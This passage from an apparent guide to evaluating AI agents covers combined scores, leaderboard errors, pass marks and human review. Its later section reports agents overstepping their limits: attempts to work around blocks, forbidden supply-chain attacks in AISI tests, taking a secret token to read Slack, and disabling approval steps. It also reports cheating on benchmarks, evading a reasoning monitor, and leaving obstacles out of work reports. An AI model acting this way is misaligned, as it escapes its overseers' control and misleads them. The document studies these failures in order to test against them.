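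The choice of weights can change which agent scores higher. Doubling the weight of behaviour in the ProofAgent Index gives the healthcare agent 73 and the finance agent 83. Doubling the weight of governance instead gives the healthcare agent 82 and the finance agent 80. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and using equal weights is also a choice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining scores is subjective, and recommend looking at the individual measures that matter for the job.

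A combined score can also look much more precise than it is. The index has two decimal places, but each agent's scores come from 25 turns. If the healthcare agent's behaviour score were the share of turns it handled correctly, the true figure could plausibly be between 34% and 70%. Even with the other three scores fixed, the index could then be between 72 and 86, which reaches into the "ready" band.

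Goodhart's law applies to a combined score too, since a team can raise it by improving whatever is easiest to improve. Microsoft warns that the work isn't finished if a score has risen only because the team removed difficult cases.

A combined score is therefore much more useful for choosing between acceptable agents than for deciding whether an agent is acceptable.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

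Cost is a good example of a measurement to keep separate. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, in 21,730 trials that cost about $40,000. They plotted accuracy against cost and marked the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each cost.

On one benchmark of scientific tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 30% and one built on o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Whether three percentage points are worth five times the price depends on the buyer, so a leaderboard can't combine accuracy and cost into one score that suits everyone. The most expensive model tested reached the cost-accuracy frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks.

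Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. A score combining accuracy and cost would have improved sharply for an agent using it, even though the agent was no better at its job.

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers note that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details. They also found that the built-in examples for one airline agent contained test tasks, so they excluded that agent's results.

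Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is still online but has stopped adding new models while the team concentrates on reliability. According to Liu's (2026) audit, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, some of the leaderboard's existing figures are wrong.

The problem shows up in a March 2026 copy of Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, where two agents tie for first place with 56% accuracy. One uses o4-mini in a harness built for customer-service tasks and cost $11.36 to test. The other uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a general-purpose harness and cost $42.11. The o4-mini agent seems the obvious choice, because it is equally accurate and cost about a quarter as much to test.

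Liu found errors in both columns. The software had counted some model calls twice. Of the 134 runs he checked, the reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 and correct in 46. The Claude agent appears to cost 3.7 times as much as the o4-mini agent, but the true ratio could be from 1.9 to 7.4, depending on whether either figure is doubled.

The accuracy figures aren't comparable either. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general-purpose harness often ended conversations differently. The grader ran on 98% of trials in the customer-service harness but only 51% in the general-purpose one, and the leaderboard counted the ungraded trials as failures.

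On the tasks that involve the airline's database, grading the missing trials raised the general-purpose harness's score from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap between the two harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in that harness rose from 52% to 60% on those tasks, so its 56% on the leaderboard is probably too low.

The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings in October 2026, but as of 3 November they had not changed the published figures. Reporting accuracy and cost separately didn't prevent the mistakes, but the maintainers had also published the logs, so an outsider could find the mistakes. If the leaderboard had shown only one combined score, readers would have been even less likely to notice that something was wrong.

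Liu recommends showing every score with the share of trials that the grader scored. For the refund agent, "90% correct, 300 of 300 trials graded" is much better evidence than "90% correct" alone.

### Combining the refund agent's results

The success rate needs no weights because a trial fails if any check fails. But this means a needless hand-over counts the same as a payment to a stranger, so the shop also needs hard blocks and separate minimums.

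| How the result counts | Results |
|---|---|
| Hard block | Paying someone without confirming their identity, exceeding the $100 limit (including by splitting a refund), revealing another customer's order, or claiming an approval that nobody gave |
| Separate minimum | Success rate, missed hand-overs, needless hand-overs, accurate closing messages |
| Reported beside the others | Customer rating, speed, cost, and the share of trials graded |

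To decide whether a failure belongs in the top row, the shop can ask whether it would release an otherwise perfect agent that had failed in this way. It would probably accept an agent that sometimes hands over an easy case, but not one that has learned to split refunds.

If an employee confirms a hard block, the shop should find the cause, fix it and test the new version on fresh cases. It should report the original failure alongside the new results, so that whoever approves the release can judge whether the fix addresses the cause or only the case that exposed it.

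When several versions clear all the hard blocks and minimums, the shop can choose the one with the highest success rate. If the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, it can choose the cheapest.

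## Setting the pass mark and the amount of human review

The shop has decided which results need a separate minimum but has not yet set those minimums. Whether a 90% success rate is good enough depends on what the agent's mistakes cost, how well employees do the same work, and how many of the agent's decisions someone will check before any money is transferred.

### The cost of a mistake and the demands of a regulator

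Suppose a chat costs the shop $4.00 with an employee and $0.50 with the agent, a saving of $3.50. Suppose also that employees fail 8% of cases under the shop's success rule. If an average mistake costs L dollars, the agent saves money as long as its failure rate f stays below:

f = 0.08 + 3.50 / L

| Average cost of a mistake | Highest acceptable failure rate | Lowest acceptable success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
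| $20 | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| $100 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| $500 | 8.7% | 91.3% |

The shop can accept an agent much worse than its staff when mistakes cost little, but the agent has to be nearly as good as them when mistakes are expensive, because the saving then hardly matters. The formula uses an average, so the hard blocks are still needed. It also leaves out costs to other people, such as the loss to a customer who is wrongly refused $60 and never complains.

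A regulator may set part of the pass mark. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, so a bank can test its agent just above and just below that amount and block deployment if the agent misses a required report. Regulators have given less guidance on how often an agent must be right overall. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) argue in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that existing AI rules specify what an organisation must verify but not how to verify it.

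The law can still make a single error expensive. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it processed real cases without its decisions taking effect. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Vietnamese law holds the bank liable for a missed match, no matter who built the agent.

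### Comparing the agent with people

Many organisations would accept an agent that does the job as well as their staff, but they first have to measure how well their staff do it. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) attempts this across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience each turned a piece of real work into a task, with a request, any reference files and their own finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average.

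For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with a model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as or better than the professional's. Parity on this measure is slightly above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess the author from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

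These scores date from 2025, and newer models have replaced all the ones tested. The baseline also has limits that newer scores would share:

- The request contains all the necessary context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.
- The tasks exclude work that depends on conversation with other people, personal data, company software or extensive unwritten knowledge. A refund chat needs at least the first three.
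- The comparison is with one professional's product, so it doesn't show how much professionals differ.
- A win rate doesn't show how bad the losing products were. A slightly untidy spreadsheet and a disastrous one both count as one loss.

The shop can build a more relevant baseline by having several employees handle the same test cases as the agent, using the same sandbox and simulated customers. Graders should apply the same success rule without knowing who handled each chat. The shop should compare the kinds of mistakes as well as their number, since employees may fail 8% of cases without ever paying a stranger.

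### Comparing it with the previous version

Once an agent is in use, the simplest pass mark is that a new version must be at least as good as the old one. Newer models do not always meet it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of business workflows, by 69% to 60%, but rated it about 45 Elo points lower on an adaptation of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, the newer model would win about 44% of direct comparisons. The newer model took 24 turns per task, and the older one took 45. An Elo rating ranks models against each other, so this result does not show how either compares with a professional.

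The shop should run both versions on the same cases and look at those where the results differ. Suppose the new version passes 12 cases that the old one failed, and fails six that the old one passed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new version would still occur about 12% of the time.

A rule of "no worse than last time" can also let quality slip. If ten releases are each one point worse than the one before, a drop that a small test can't detect, the agent ends up ten points below where it started. The shop therefore needs a fixed minimum score as well.

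### The trouble with a bare cut-off

Tuan and Sanyal propose a "simulation gate" that approves an agent for release if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios and blocks it if it passes fewer than 80%. An authorised person must decide on agents that score in between. Their design puts the gate in the infrastructure, where the agent's own application code can't bypass it, and sets higher pass marks for agents with more autonomy.

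The thresholds are easy to understand, but the gate compares them with the observed score without accounting for its uncertainty. With 50 scenarios, an agent needs 48 passes to be approved. An agent with a true success rate of 93% has about a 31% chance of reaching 48.

| True success rate | Chance of approval with 50 cases | Chance of approval with 500 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 11% | under 0.1% |
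| 93% | 31% | 4% |
| 95% | 54% | 55% |
| 97% | 81% | 99% |

The gate also sends a good agent, with a true rate of 97%, to the human decision-maker almost one time in five.

Adding test cases makes the result more reliable, except for an agent right at the threshold, which passes about half the time however large the test is. If the shop wants evidence that the true rate is at least 95%, it has to compare the lower confidence bound with the pass mark. For 48 passes out of 50 (96%), that bound is about 88%.

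Tuan and Sanyal's design also requires the test scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, but in their pilot the best method of generating scenarios covered only 48.3%. An agent could score 95% on such a test with about half the rules untested. Tuan and Sanyal propose the gate but did not show that the agents it approves do better in use.

### Microsoft's thresholds by level of risk

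Microsoft treats scores as signals to interpret and varies the thresholds with the risk. Its guidance asks what happens when the agent is wrong, how often people will rely on the behaviour in question, how quickly a person can step in, and whether the users are employees, customers or part of a regulated industry. It offers these starting points:

| Type of agent | Safety and compliance | Core business | Other capabilities |
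|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-risk internal tool, with every output reviewed | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Medium-risk, customer-facing | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| High-risk, regulated or financial | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| Safety-critical, with limited oversight | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The refund agent could belong in either of the middle rows. It serves customers and most of its errors are recoverable, but it also moves money. The core-business threshold is 85% in one row and 92% in the other, so the shop should write down its reasons for choosing a row before it sees the agent's score.

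Microsoft also recommends running the full test at least three times and averaging the scores. If the score varies by more than 10% between runs, the team should check the grader before blaming the agent. For sets of 50 or more cases, Microsoft treats a change of 5% as meaningful. That is optimistic, because the score of an agent with an 85% chance of passing each of 50 cases would often change that much between two three-run averages by chance. The thresholds are reasonable starting points for discussion, but a safety score of 99% means little if it comes from only 50 cases.

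The table's lowest thresholds are for the tool that has a person review every output. That makes sense if the reviewers catch the mistakes, but the table has no standard for how much review is enough or how good the reviewers have to be.

### Counting the reviewers as part of the system

READY, the method from Chatrath and colleagues, calculates the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together. In its simplest form, the agent finishes each case, and a rule then either accepts the result or sends it to a person. The reliability of the whole system is:

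R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly.

Take two invented agents that are each right 72% of the time alone. The shop reviews the 30% of cases in which the agent is least confident, and reviewed cases end correctly 90% of the time. The first agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so its success rate on the accepted cases rises to 80%:

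R = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 83%

The second agent's confidence has nothing to do with whether it is right, so its accepted cases are no better than the rest:

R = 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 77.4%

To reach 83% with the second agent, the shop would have to review about 61% of its cases, twice as many as with the first.

Good routing concentrates the first agent's mistakes in the cases it sends for review, so it is right in only 53% of them. Suppose an employee needs three minutes to check a case and five to handle one from scratch. Checking each case and redoing the wrong ones takes an average of 3 + 0.47 × 5 = 5.35 minutes, so the employee would be quicker ignoring the agent's answers. In general, checking saves time only if the agent's success rate on the reviewed cases is higher than the checking time divided by the time to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found potential savings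 from a similar arrangement, in which an expert tries the model and does the task alone if the result is unsatisfactory, but their tasks take hours rather than minutes.

### Choosing the review rule on one half and testing it on the other

Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to the clinical audits, counting a case as a success if the verdict was correct. They randomly split the 750 cases into two sets of 375. Each of the 16 systems had output a confidence percentage with every verdict. Under the rule, the hospital would accept verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician.

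For a target reliability of 76%, the procedure was:

1. On the development half, find the threshold that needs the least review while keeping the estimated reliability at or above 81%. The extra five points allow for the threshold fitting that half too well.
2. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the held-out half.
3. Calculate the lower 95% confidence bound on the success rate of the accepted cases, and put it into the formula in place of a.
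4. Qualify the system only if the result is at least 76%.

Nobody reviewed the cases in the experiment, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%.

Claude Sonnet 5's threshold sent 29.6% of the held-out cases to review and accepted the other 264. The published figures imply that the model was right in about 221 of the accepted cases, or 84%, with a lower bound of about 79.5%. With 90% accuracy on the reviewed cases, the lower bound for the whole system's accuracy is 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 82.6%, which is above the target.

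Across 31 targets and 16 systems, 95% of the chosen rules qualified on the held-out half with the five-point margin, compared with only 46% without it. A team that tunes its review rule and reports the result on the same cases should expect a similar risk that the rule will fall short on new cases.

### What the 16 systems needed

| System | Right alone (development half) | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
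|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |
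| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clinicians reviewed all of Gemini's cases, so its 90% is the success rate assumed for the clinicians. It stated only five different confidence levels across all its cases, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the development half.

GLM-5.2 matched the most accurate systems on the development half, and its estimated reliability was above 76%, so it would have passed a cut-off based on that estimate alone. It failed because the lower bound was only 72.5%. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases.

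Chatrath and colleagues' main example compares GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5. The two were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of its cases reviewed and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. In a hospital with 1,000 audits, clinicians would have to check 96 more with GPT-5.4. They attribute the difference to Sonnet 5's stated confidence, which better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one of each, Sonnet 5 states higher confidence in the right one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

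However, the accuracies are close only on the development half. The breakdown by verdict implies that on the held-out half Sonnet 5 was right in 282 of 375 cases (75.2%) and GPT-5.4 in 260 (69.3%). The thresholds came from the development half, so accuracy still explains little of the difference in the amount of review. But part of Sonnet 5's higher final reliability comes from its greater accuracy on the held-out cases, rather than from better routing.

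Comparing how much human review systems need at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the development half, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet Qwen needed nearly twice as much review, because its available confidence thresholds were far apart and the nearest one that met the target overshot it by 11 points. A buyer should compare systems over a range of targets.

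A system that costs more per case can be cheaper overall if fewer of its cases need human review. Opus 5 cost $1.13 more per case than Sonnet 5, but the share of its cases needing review was 7.2 percentage points lower. Opus 5 is cheaper to operate if each clinician review costs more than about $16.

Stated confidence was a weak guide for every system. When the systems called a case medically ambiguous, they were right 34% of the time but reported an average confidence of 80%. Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to review regardless of stated confidence, expecting this to waste clinicians' time. Averaged over all targets, this approach needed slightly less review than using confidence alone, 48.9% compared with 53.0%. They conclude that using both would work better than either alone. The shop could likewise review every refund with a conflicting delivery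 record, as well as those where the agent reports being unsure.

### How good the reviewers have to be

A system that meets the 76% target may still get almost one audit in four wrong. That is a modest standard for a hospital, but READY could not have supported a much higher one here. The agents were always less than 90% reliable on the cases they handled without review, so with reviewers who were 90% reliable, no combination of the two could exceed 90%. At a target of 85%, every system needed human review in more than 90% of cases.

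The amount of review needed therefore depends heavily on the assumed 90%. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered it to 80%, the average review share across all targets rose from 53% to 76%. At the 76% target, GPT-5.4's share rose from 39.2% to 68.8%, and nine of the 16 systems needed every case reviewed. The stricter success rule, which also excludes disqualifying process defects, raised the average review share to 70%. The paper's text says neither Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.4 could be deployed under that rule, but its results show both qualifying, with review shares of 41.6% and 46.9%.

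READY reports the lowest value of h at which each rule would still qualify. For Sonnet 5 it is 68%, which leaves plenty of room for error. For GPT-5.6 Luna it is 89%, so the system would no longer qualify if the clinicians were even slightly worse than assumed.

Some evidence suggests 90% is plausible. Two clinicians who were each right 90% of the time, and made unrelated mistakes, would agree on at least 81% of cases. In the benchmark's check, two clinicians agreed on 80% of 25 cases. But those were not the cases in which an agent was least confident, which may also be the hardest for people. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that h can change depending on which cases a rule selects.

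Reviewers may also defer to the agent. The first invented agent is right in 53% of the cases it sends for review. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of its correct answers, they have to find and fix about 81% of its mistakes to reach h = 90%. If they fix only half of its mistakes, h falls to 76% and the reliability of the whole system falls from 83% to 79%. If they approve everything, the system is right 72% of the time, the same as with no reviewers.

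Research that Chatrath and colleagues cite suggests this is a real danger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, though they could still do better than people working without AI. So the shop can't measure how well employees decide refunds from scratch and assume they will do as well when they can see the agent's answer. Other studies in the same review identify over-reliance on AI as a central way human review fails. Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can give false assurance when the overseers can't do the checking.

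Tiredness could make this worse, particularly as agents improve. An employee who has approved 60 correct refunds in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. READY's results don't measure this effect, because no clinician reviewed anything.

The shop can measure the reviewers' detection rate by adding known mistakes to the review queue on ordinary working days, without telling the reviewers which cases they are. The payment tool should not act on these cases. If employees catch 24 of 30 planted mistakes, their detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 63% to 90%. The shop should repeat the test at the end of a shift and in a busy week.

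### The refund agent's pass mark

Suppose the shop's employees succeed in 92% of the test cases. The shop decides that the lower confidence bound on the combined success rate of the agent and its reviewers must be at least 92%. This is stricter than the cost calculation requires, even if the average mistake costs $500.

The shop uses its development cases to choose a rule that sends a refund for review if the agent's confidence is low, the records conflict, or the customer has had several recent refunds. An employee must approve these refunds before the payment tool releases the money, because a review after payment would catch mistakes too late to prevent them. Refunds above $100 still go straight to an employee, as the specification requires.

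The shop then freezes the rule and runs 300 held-out cases, with these invented results:

| | Result | Success rate | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted without review (80% of cases) | 230 of 240 correct | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| Employees' reviews, measured separately | 94 of 100 correct | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Agent and reviewers together | | 95.5% | 92.1% |

The result narrowly clears the pass mark. Each of the two lower bounds has a 5% chance of being too high, so the shop can claim only about 90% confidence in the combined figure. To claim 95%, it would need stricter bounds, and this agent would then miss the mark. The shop should choose its confidence level before it sees the results.

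The shop also has to check that it has enough staff time for the reviews it has assumed. With 1,000 chats a week, the rule produces 200 reviews, which take ten hours at three minutes each. If staff have only five hours, they will have to rush, and the 94% will no longer apply.

If the agent had missed the pass mark, the shop could have improved it, given it a narrower job or reviewed more of its work, and then tested the new arrangement on fresh cases. Lowering the pass mark to 91% after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of having one.

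The hard blocks still apply when people review some of the agent's decisions. Under this rule, 80% of those decisions take effect before anyone looks at them, and they would include a payment to an impostor if the agent was confident about it.

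## Checking for dangerous capability and for acting beyond instructions

The refund agent has cleared its pass mark, but almost every test so far has measured how well it handles refunds. An agent that does its job well may still be unfit for release. Its model might be able to do serious damage if misused, or the agent might break its limits in ordinary work because doing so helps it finish a task. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that a model skilled at reaching a goal won't necessarily do what the person meant, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

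### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An agent needs separate tests for dangerous capabilities and propensities. Researchers use "dangerous capability" to mean the ability to do serious damage, and "propensity" to mean an agent's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as overstepping its limits when it has the chance.

| | Dangerous capability | Propensity to overstep |
|---|---|---|
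| Question | What could the model do if somebody pushed it as far as it can go? | What does the agent do when breaking a rule would help? |
| Test | Set a harmful goal, with good tools, a large budget and the safeguards off | Set a legitimate task, with a forbidden shortcut within reach |
| Why the result may be too low | The testers didn't try hard enough | The shortcut wasn't tempting, or the agent recognised the test |
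| Response to a bad result | Restrict who can use the ability, and guard the model itself | Retrain the model, remove permissions or delay the release |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested GPT-6 Astra both for dangerous capability and for acting beyond instructions. Its capability test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The agents' only goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

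AISI switched off the models' safeguards to see what they could do without them. The result doesn't prove that they could break into a well-defended company, because nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

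An agent that breaks into a network when told to is following instructions, so AISI needed a different test to find out whether an agent would attack something it had no permission to access.

### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to act. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one at the Critical level could open up entirely new ones.

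Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it, because employees or test agents could do damage with it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

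- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI used several kinds of evidence to judge whether Astra had reached this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Answers to some of these problems might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it compromised both.

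OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, but no single score was decisive. The first condition gives no number for "many", and the expert assessment OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system.

OpenAI also acted before it was sure. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it confirmed the designation more than three weeks later. This was the right order, because underrating a dangerous ability is a worse mistake than overrating it. A developer should therefore act on the highest level that the evidence still allows. The shop, by contrast, judged its agent's success rate by the lower confidence bound because overrating the agent was the worse mistake.

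OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Management then decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, argues that the document is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The post also points out that OpenAI had not yet settled how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to settle much of that in the summer of 2026, when a Critical model was already in development.

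Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each company names the abilities it considers dangerous, tests its models for them and ties safeguards to the results. Each company also judges for itself whether its model has reached a capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a "critical capability level".

### Testing whether an agent stays within its limits

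OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of whether a model respects restrictions. In one, a second model that reviews risky commands has just refused a request from the agent. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the task, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or bypasses the reviewer. In another, the agent meets an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. A third gives the agent extremely hard hacking problems and includes a honeypot, which is a second copy of the answer on a system that isn't part of the task.

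The table shows how often each model overstepped in these tests, and in one by AISI.

| Test | What counts as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal by a reviewer (OpenAI) | Retrying the command or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Warning or access error (OpenAI) | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot (OpenAI) | Attacking the system that holds the second answer | 55.4% | 0% |
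| Out-of-scope software (AISI) | Completing an attack on it | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra is much better than its predecessor in the first three rows and much worse in the last, so a company that had seen only one of these tests could have drawn either conclusion, depending on which test it was.

AISI ran its test before Astra's release and published the result on September 28. It gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The models were forbidden to carry out a supply chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated the internet, the software projects and their developers, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra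 ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5, an even older model, never completed an attack.

OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, gives lower figures from the same evaluation. Astra overstepped in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card was published, so the 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different sets of runs. Either way, clear instructions prevented most of the attacks but not all.

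Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of runs, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply.

Part of the gap between Astra and Sol may come from a difference in skill, because a weaker model that tries to attack and fails does not count as having completed an attack. But AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of forbidden activity at a higher rate, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

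An agent's behavior also depends on the kind of temptation it meets. OpenAI's honeypot test used two planted systems, and OpenAI warns that a result of zero there is limited evidence about other tasks. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, yet it cheated in 11.4% of runs in an earlier set of AISI's cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. All five models in those tests cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. A team therefore has to test its agent with the temptations the agent will meet in its own job.

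These tests all set traps for the agent, so they don't show how often it oversteps in ordinary work. To estimate that, OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce a new final turn using simulated tools. A monitoring model then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's.

In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read the company's Slack messages. In another, Astra set up an automated helper with every available permission and turned off the approval step.

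Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a test of 300 ordinary cases would have only a 17% chance of including at least one such failure, so a team also needs the traps.

### Four release decisions in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after designating it Critical. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its security. At release, OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

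OpenAI argued that it had covered two routes to harm: a malicious user misusing the model, and the model itself acting without permission. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used filters in addition to the model's own refusals. To guard against the model acting without permission, OpenAI relied on the scope tests and on a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

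OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the monitor has become less dependable. Astra controls what appears in its written reasoning better than Sol does, and it could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI responds that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. The case for release therefore depends heavily on the scope tests, and AISI's result is the strongest evidence against relying on them. OpenAI published AISI's early figures in the system card on the day of release.

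Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's statement included no failure rate or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

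The two decisions rightly differ. A developer can keep a dangerous ability away from most customers and still sell them access to the model's other abilities. But a tendency to overstep can appear in any task where the agent has tools and meets an obstacle, so the developer has to change the model, restrict what every agent built on it may do, or delay deployment.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model OpenAI has released to the public. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer and users intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Problems with how the model reported its work were one of the two faults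 that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. But the system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 5.5, also in September, depended on which capability thresholds the model had reached. Anthropic treated one threshold for chemical and biological weapons as reached and the next as not reached. Treating the lower threshold as reached is cautious even if the evidence is incomplete, but declaring that the model hasn't reached the higher one is riskier and requires evidence that the testers really tried to bring out its full ability.

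### Can developers move a threshold once it matters?

Developers set their own thresholds, judge their own models against them and can change the thresholds afterwards. Critics object that developers may loosen or abandon these limits as soon as keeping them becomes expensive.

OpenAI has already changed its rules. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version limited deployment or development based on a model's level of risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. That may work, but a high score for persuasion no longer triggers the framework's safeguards.

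Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if one developer stops while close rivals continue, it falls behind and the dangerous models may be built anyway, perhaps by a less careful company.

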